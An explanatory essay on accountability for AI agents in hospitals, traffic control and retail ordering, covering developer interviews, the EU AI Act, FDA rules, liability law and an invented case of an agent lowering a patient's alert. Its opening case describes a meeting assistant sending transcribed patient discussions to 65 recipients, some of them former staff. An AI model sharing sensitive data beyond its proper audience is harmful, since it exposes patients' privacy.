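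An agent can cause trouble with very little authority. In 2024, a meeting assistant from the company Otter joined a hospital physicians' meeting in Ontario through a recurring calendar invitation. Without needing access to medical records, it transcribed discussions of seven patients and emailed a summary to the 65 people on the invitation, some of whom no longer worked at the hospital.

Prakash, Lind and Sisodia (2026), in *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare*, propose a way to stop agents from keeping permissions they no longer need. Each agent would have an entry in a central register with a named owner, and the hospital would cancel its credentials when it retired the agent. In their simulations, a full system of such controls reduced incidents by 56% to 63% compared with no controls. The result depends on probabilities they assumed, so it can't show how much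 a real hospital would gain. When the simulated hospital stopped halfway through introducing the controls, about 80% of the benefit disappeared.

### What developers do in practice

Better rules won't help much if developers don't know how to apply them. In the IBM interviews, 13 of the 35 developers struggled because mature controls for agents didn't exist, and 17 worried that the available controls were inconsistent. Many of those controls used language models, so they could be as unpredictable as the agents they were checking. Ten had trouble assessing the risks, partly because they lacked realistic test cases with known right answers.

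Cost was another obstacle. Twenty-two developers said that controls increased engineering costs, and 12 described a trade-off with the agent's performance. Nine had put off safety work because of time pressure. They prioritized risks to the product's success, such as poor performance or losing customers, over wider effects on society.

Developers most often made agents safer by limiting the qualities that define an agent. Fifteen developers restricted how freely an agent could adapt, for example by replacing its choices with a fixed sequence of steps. Eight limited its tools, and seven required a person to confirm or revise its actions. Lee and colleagues see this as a conflict between capability and control. The lost capability may matter less for routine stock orders, because a fixed formula often works as well as a language model, or better.

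The interviews can't show how common these problems are elsewhere. All the developers worked at one company, mostly on products for areas such as customer support and IT, not hospitals or traffic. They had also worked on reducing agents' risks, so developers in general may pay less attention to those risks.

Fifteen of the developers felt only limited responsibility for some risks, either because another team had built the component or because they considered the problem outside their job. One agent relied on another team's tool, which had a security weakness. Fixing it wasn't a priority for that team, so the agent's developers had to look for a workaround.

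## Who is responsible when an automated decision causes harm

An injured person needs somebody to answer for the harm, even if developers who treated the risk as another team's problem were right about who built the faulty part. "Responsible" can mean that someone could have prevented the harm, has to explain it or has to pay for it, and these are often different people. Suppose a contractor sets the walking time at a crossing too short, and a car hits a pedestrian who is still in the road. The contractor could have prevented the injury, the city has to explain it, and the city's insurer may pay.

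### The responsibility gap

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that there may be nobody to blame for what some machines do. People normally answer for a machine because they can predict and control what it does. A program that learns can end up following rules that nobody wrote. Its maker then can't predict its actions and its operator can't control them, so blaming either would be unfair. A traffic-signal controller trained by machine learning fits this description, and so does a language-model agent.

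One objection is that people can be responsible for taking a risk even if they can't predict the exact result. The owner of a dog that bites doesn't know whom it will bite next, but is still at fault for letting it loose. Similarly, a retailer that gives an agent no spending cap can predict that some orders will be wrong, even if it can't tell which. Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), argues that there are several ways to hold people responsible, and that some still apply when nobody expected what the machine did.

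These replies don't cover a case in which everyone was careful. Even if a vendor tests an agent thoroughly and a hospital introduces it in stages, a rare error may still kill a patient. But the same thing happens when a well-tested drug has an unknown side effect. The law can make a manufacturer pay without deciding that anyone deserves blame, so the gap is a bigger problem for blame than for compensation.

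### The moral crumple zone

Blame can also fall on someone who had little control. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish named this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in an automated system, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the companies behind it. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. Many accounts focused on the pilots' mistakes and paid less attention to how automation had left them short of practice.

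In an experiment by Awad and colleagues (2020), people read about crashes in which a driver and an automated car shared control and both made mistakes. They blamed the driver more than the car.

The main objection to shifting blame away from the person nearest an automated system is that this person is sometimes at fault. In 2017 RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, couldn't find a sedative in a computerised drug cabinet. She overrode the cabinet, mistakenly took out a drug that causes paralysis and gave it to a patient, who died. A jury convicted her of criminally negligent homicide in 2022, and the judge sentenced her to three years' probation. Prosecutors did not charge the hospital, although Vaught said that nurses there routinely overrode the cabinets. She seems to have taken the blame for failures in the wider system, but she had also missed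 several warnings, including one on the cap of the vial.

Elish's idea is based on a few detailed cases, so it can't show how often blame is misplaced. It also doesn't settle who was at fault in a new case. To judge that, it helps to ask whether the operator could have noticed the error, understood it, acted in time and overruled the system.

### Which systems the EU AI Act covers

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two routes into this class. One covers AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment under listed EU laws, and the other covers uses listed in Annex III of the Act.

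Annex III includes safety components in the management of road traffic. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) gives AI that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights as an example of a high-risk system, but excludes software that analyses traffic without directly changing anything. A system like Surtrac would therefore probably be covered, while Google's Green Light, which suggests timings to engineers, probably would not.

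Under the draft, a traffic system is high-risk only if its user is a road authority or operator that the national government has designated as critical, so two cities could run the same software and have different duties.

The draft dates from May 2026, and in July the EU changed the definition it interprets. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a component has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. The regulation's preamble excludes systems that serve only to improve performance or efficiency. A vendor could argue that its controller exists to reduce delay and is therefore exempt.

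The definition still includes any component whose failure endangers people, whatever its purpose. Under the draft guidelines, readers should also consider whether a backup system would prevent the harm. A signal monitor would prevent conflicting green lights, but it wouldn't help a pedestrian who gives up on a ten-minute red light and crosses. The vendor and an injured pedestrian could each cite the text to support their case.

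AI that monitors patients is usually high-risk under the AI Act's product route, because EU law generally requires an outside assessment of software that informs diagnosis or treatment. The ways a regulated product could realistically fail can also make it high-risk, according to *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, a summary by the law firm Paul Weiss. Device law puts closed-loop treatment systems in its strictest class. But the AI Act doesn't apply to software that only follows rules written by people, so an insulin pump with a hand-written control formula may only have to meet device law.

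In December 2025, the European Commission proposed exempting AI medical devices from the EU AI Act's high-risk requirements, as Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center explains. Parliament and the member states kept these devices fully within the Act in the 2026 amendments, according to the law firm Gleiss Lutz. However, they allowed the Commission to relax particular duties where device law already gives equal protection.

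Ordinary stock ordering is outside the EU AI Act's high-risk class, apparently even in a hospital pharmacy. The high-risk duties all apply to an agent that sorts alerts about diabetic patients, but almost none apply to a stock-ordering agent, even if its mistake leaves the hospital without insulin. Under the Act, any organisation that uses AI is still expected to help its staff learn about it.

The law firm Cuatrecasas notes that human involvement doesn't rule out high-risk status under the draft guidelines, so an organisation can't avoid that status just by having a person approve each action.

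### Duties and dates under the AI Act

The provider of a high-risk system, usually its developer, must design it so that people can understand its limits, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias. The system must record events automatically.

The deployer is the organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital or a road authority. It must follow the provider's instructions and assign supervision to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the system appears dangerous, the deployer must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities. It must also keep any logs it controls for at least six months.

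The Act does not limit how much one supervisor may have to watch. A regulator might decide that a nurse who received 200 alerts a shift lacked the necessary support, but would have to work out what number was reasonable.

The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that seriously affect them. That right covers most uses in Annex III but excludes critical infrastructure, including road traffic, and AI that is high-risk only as part of a medical device. A driver or patient would have to rely on other laws, such as those on data protection or medical records.

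None of the high-risk duties applies yet. They would have started in August 2026 for uses in Annex III and a year later for regulated products, but the 2026 amendments postponed both dates:

| System | When the high-risk duties apply |
|---|---|
| Traffic control and other uses in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in medical devices and other regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| System already on the market on the relevant date | Only after a significant change to its design |
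| Older system intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025) records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, when the timeline was last updated, they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems.

The exemption for older systems covers every unit of a design, including those sold later. If a company sells its first patient monitor of a given design in July 2028, it can keep selling new ones without meeting the duties, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. This could give companies a reason to put off improvements. A language-model agent would probably lose the exemption sooner, since replacing the underlying model looks like a significant change.

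### When US law treats software as a medical device

In the United States, the FDA regulates medical devices, but in 2016 Congress exempted software for clinicians that meets four conditions. The software can't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from a device that measures the patient, according to *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) by the law firm Cooley. It must work with medical information, such as a patient's diagnoses and test results, and its purpose must be to support a health professional's decisions. The professional must also be able to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they don't rely mainly on the software, as Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains.

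On 6 January 2026 the FDA relaxed its interpretation of these conditions. It had previously objected to software that gave a single recommendation instead of several options. It now intends not to enforce the device rules against such software when only one option is "clinically appropriate", a term it doesn't define. The National Law Review reports that the agency also stopped treating time-critical decisions as a reason for software to fail the condition about supporting clinicians.

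Dropping the reference to time doesn't give clinicians more time. The statute still requires that they be able to check the basis for a recommendation, and a nurse with 20 seconds may be unable to do so, however clear the software's explanation is.

Software that relies only on separate measurements can generally qualify for the exemption, according to Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*. A tool that compares one blood-pressure reading with a patient's diagnoses might therefore be exempt, while one that analyses a continuous heart trace would not. The FDA made these changes without asking for public comment. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls this unusual for revisions of this size and notes that the guidance doesn't specifically mention AI.

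According to the training organisation CITI Program's summary of the FDA's position, exempt software informs a professional's judgement but doesn't replace or direct it. An automated insulin pump can't meet that test because no professional reviews each dose, and an agent that changed heart medicines by itself would fail for the same reason. An agent like Sentinel is harder to classify because it effectively decides alone whenever it dismisses a reading that nobody else checks.

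A manufacturer normally needs new clearance for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. In 2022 Congress let manufacturers get some changes approved in advance. The manufacturer submits a plan describing the changes, how it will test them and what could go wrong. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. This process suits a model that the manufacturer retrains each year on new data and tests against fixed targets. It fits less well when the device runs on another company's language model, because the manufacturer may not know how the next version will behave.

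### Paying without proof of fault in the EU

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product even if the manufacturer was careful. It also explicitly counts software and AI systems as products, whereas the 1985 directive left the status of software unclear.

The claimant still has to prove a defect, an injury and a link between them. A product is defective if it was less safe than people were entitled to expect. One missed emergency doesn't prove a defect, since no alert system catches every case. A defect could be very hard to prove for a patient who has no access to the software, so a court can order the company to disclose evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes a defect. It can also presume one when the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the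 claimant has shown that a defect is likely.

A manufacturer can't escape liability by arguing that a fault arrived in a later update, if it controlled that update. A hospital that substantially modifies an agent and puts it into use can become liable as a manufacturer.

In a 2015 case about Boston Scientific pacemakers and implanted defibrillators, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that if a group of such devices has a potential defect, a court can treat each one as defective without proof that the particular device is faulty. A patient could therefore claim the cost of replacing a device before it failed. The same reasoning could apply to other faults shared by many units, such as a fault in every copy of a dosing program.

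The directive does nothing for a shop whose agent buys too much bread. Only individuals can claim, and purely financial losses don't count.

### Negligence and product claims in the US

Most US claims depend on state law. A patient who claims negligence must show that a hospital or clinician failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the injury. The hospital generally pays for its employees' negligence at work, and it can also be negligent itself, for example by leaving a ward short of staff. A product claim is made against the manufacturer for a defective design or inadequate warnings.

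Cases about older software suggest how courts may treat AI. Mello and Guha (2024), who reviewed the law for the *New England Journal of Medicine*, relied largely on such cases because few courts had ruled on injuries from medical AI. In *Lowe v. Cerner* (2022), a woman suffered brain damage after routine surgery. Her family argued that the design of Cerner's ordering software had delayed the oxygen monitoring her doctor intended. A federal appeals court revived the claim after a lower court had dismissed it, ruling that a jury could consider whether the software was defective. A company can therefore face a claim over a confusing screen even when a clinician entered the order.

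A patient's ability to sue over a medical device can depend on how the device reached the market. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court blocked most state-law claims about devices that had passed the FDA's full approval process. Most devices go through a less demanding review based on similarity to an existing product, and *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) left many claims about those devices open. A patient may therefore have a better chance of suing over a device that the FDA examined less closely.

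### When a city times the lights

A person who sues a US city over a traffic signal faces an extra obstacle, because governments are often immune from claims about policy and planning decisions. In *Weiss v. Fote* (1960), a jury found that Buffalo left too little time between the green lights for two intersecting roads. New York's highest court overturned the verdict because city officials had studied the timing and had a reasonable basis for it, and the court didn't want juries to redo the work of traffic engineers.

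This protection has limits. In *Turturro v. City of New York* (2016), the same court upheld a verdict that placed 40% of the fault for a boy's injuries on the city. Officials knew about speeding on the road but had not adequately studied how to slow the traffic.

An AI controller raises the question of which decision the officials actually studied. A city could argue that its engineers made a reasoned choice if they tested the controller, set its minimum and maximum times and reviewed the results. Its position would be weaker if it had installed the controller relying only on the vendor's assurances. The timing of each green light is harder to defend as policy, because no official considered it.

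A city generally has less protection from liability for broken equipment than for a deliberate plan. In Texas, for example, a city can be liable if it doesn't fix a malfunctioning signal within a reasonable time after learning about it. It isn't obvious whether a ten-minute red light that is legal but senseless counts as a malfunction. But if residents had reported it repeatedly, the city couldn't easily claim it didn't know.

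### Orders that an agent places

A firm that lets software place orders is generally bound by them. Under a US federal law from 2000, a contract isn't invalid just because an "electronic agent" made it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the firm. If the ordering agent buys 53 units instead of 23, the shop will normally have to pay for 53, because the supplier had no way to know that the order was a mistake.

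An order can be so strange that the supplier must have known it was a mistake. Singapore's highest court considered such a case in *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020). A fault on Quoine's currency exchange left B2C2's trading program without market prices, so the program sold cryptocurrency at a price its programmer had set in advance, about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades, but the court held that they were binding. Because a program has no knowledge, the judges looked at what its programmer had known, and he had not expected anyone to trade by mistake at that price.

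B2C2's program followed fixed rules. The programmer's knowledge is much less helpful with a language-model agent, because no programmer chose the price. A court might look instead at what the firm knew when it instructed the agent, or at what the firm learned from earlier mistakes.

Firms can't avoid responsibility by treating their software as a separate person. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), an airline's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his trip. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this and awarded the customer about C$650. The claim concerned misleading information, not a contract, but a retailer whose AI agent misled a supplier could expect a similar ruling.

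A spending cap in the firm's own systems may not help if an order gets past it, because the supplier doesn't know about the cap. The firm could tell its suppliers in writing that any order above $5,000 needs a buyer's confirmation. A supplier that shipped $50,000 worth of goods without that confirmation would then have a weak claim to payment.

### A patient, a nurse and a lowered alert

In an invented case, a 68-year-old man is recovering from surgery when his oxygen saturation falls to 90%. A fixed rule marks the alert urgent, which means a nurse should see him within 15 minutes. A language-model agent then searches his record and finds a diagnosis of severe lung disease, for which 90% can be normal. The diagnosis belongs to another patient, and someone filed it in this man's record by mistake. The agent recommends lowering the alert to routine, with a check within four hours, citing the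 diagnosis. The nurse, who has 14 other alerts that hour, accepts the recommendation after six seconds. Two hours later the man stops breathing and suffers brain damage.

Each party controlled something different:

| | What it could have done | Records that would show this |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Made the agent check earlier readings, which were all above 96%, before lowering an alert | Model version, instructions, the data the agent retrieved, test results and earlier complaints |
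| Hospital | Kept the patient's record accurate, barred the agent from lowering oxygen alerts, or provided more staff | Changes to the record, the agent's settings, staffing, and reviews of lowered alerts |
| Nurse | Looked at the patient or his earlier readings | What the screen showed, how long it was open and what else she was dealing with |

The vendor, the hospital and the nurse could each have prevented this injury, but the nurse had only a few seconds to do so. The vendor and the hospital could each have protected every patient by making a change in advance. If other nurses also accepted nearly all such recommendations within ten seconds, the fault is probably in the design or the staffing. Her decision looks more like a personal lapse if they usually rejected them.

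In the US, the vendor might argue that its product is exempt decision support because a nurse reviewed the recommendation, but that argument is weak here. The screen showed her a diagnosis but not the earlier readings that contradicted it, so she couldn't properly review the basis for the recommendation in the time she had.

The hospital would have to explain the injury to the family and might need the vendor's logs to do so, so its contract should guarantee access to them. Once the high-risk duties in the EU AI Act apply, a hospital could legally delete its own logs after the six-month minimum and then have none to give a patient who sued later. The Product Liability Directive gives people three years to bring a claim, from when they knew, or should have known, about the harm, the defect and who was liable.

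If the device was covered by the new directive, the man could claim from the vendor without proving carelessness. The vendor would probably blame the misfiled diagnosis. But if the agent was also defective, the hospital's mistake wouldn't reduce what the vendor owed him, and the vendor would have to recover a share from the hospital. In the US, he could sue the vendor over the product and the hospital for negligence. The hospital would normally pay for the nurse's share of the fault, although she could still face discipline from her licensing board.

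He would also have to prove that a faster response would have helped. Suppose he had a 45% chance of avoiding brain damage if a nurse came within 15 minutes, and a 15% chance after the delay. Under the traditional US rule he would receive nothing, because even with prompt care the damage was more likely than not. Some states compensate for the lost chance itself, as Massachusetts has done since *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008). If the full harm is worth $2 million:

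Compensation = (45% − 15%) × $2 million = $600,000

Hospitals may not have the records needed to work out who is responsible. Prakash and colleagues note that US health privacy law requires access and audit controls, but that there is no standard for agent-specific records, such as logs of the tools an agent used and the rules applied to each action. The named owner in their proposed register would at least give a patient's family someone to ask. But an owner who couldn't change the agent's settings or switch it off would be another crumple zone, blamed for harm they had no power to prevent.

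With complete records, investigators could test whether the misfiled diagnosis caused the agent to lower the alert. They could run the same version of the agent on the patient's record as it stood that night, then again without the diagnosis. Because a language model's answers vary, they would need to repeat each test many times. If the agent lowered the alert in 95 of 100 runs with the diagnosis and in 3 of 100 without it, the diagnosis almost certainly made the difference. If it lowered the alert about equally often in both tests, the vendor could not blame the misfiled diagnosis.
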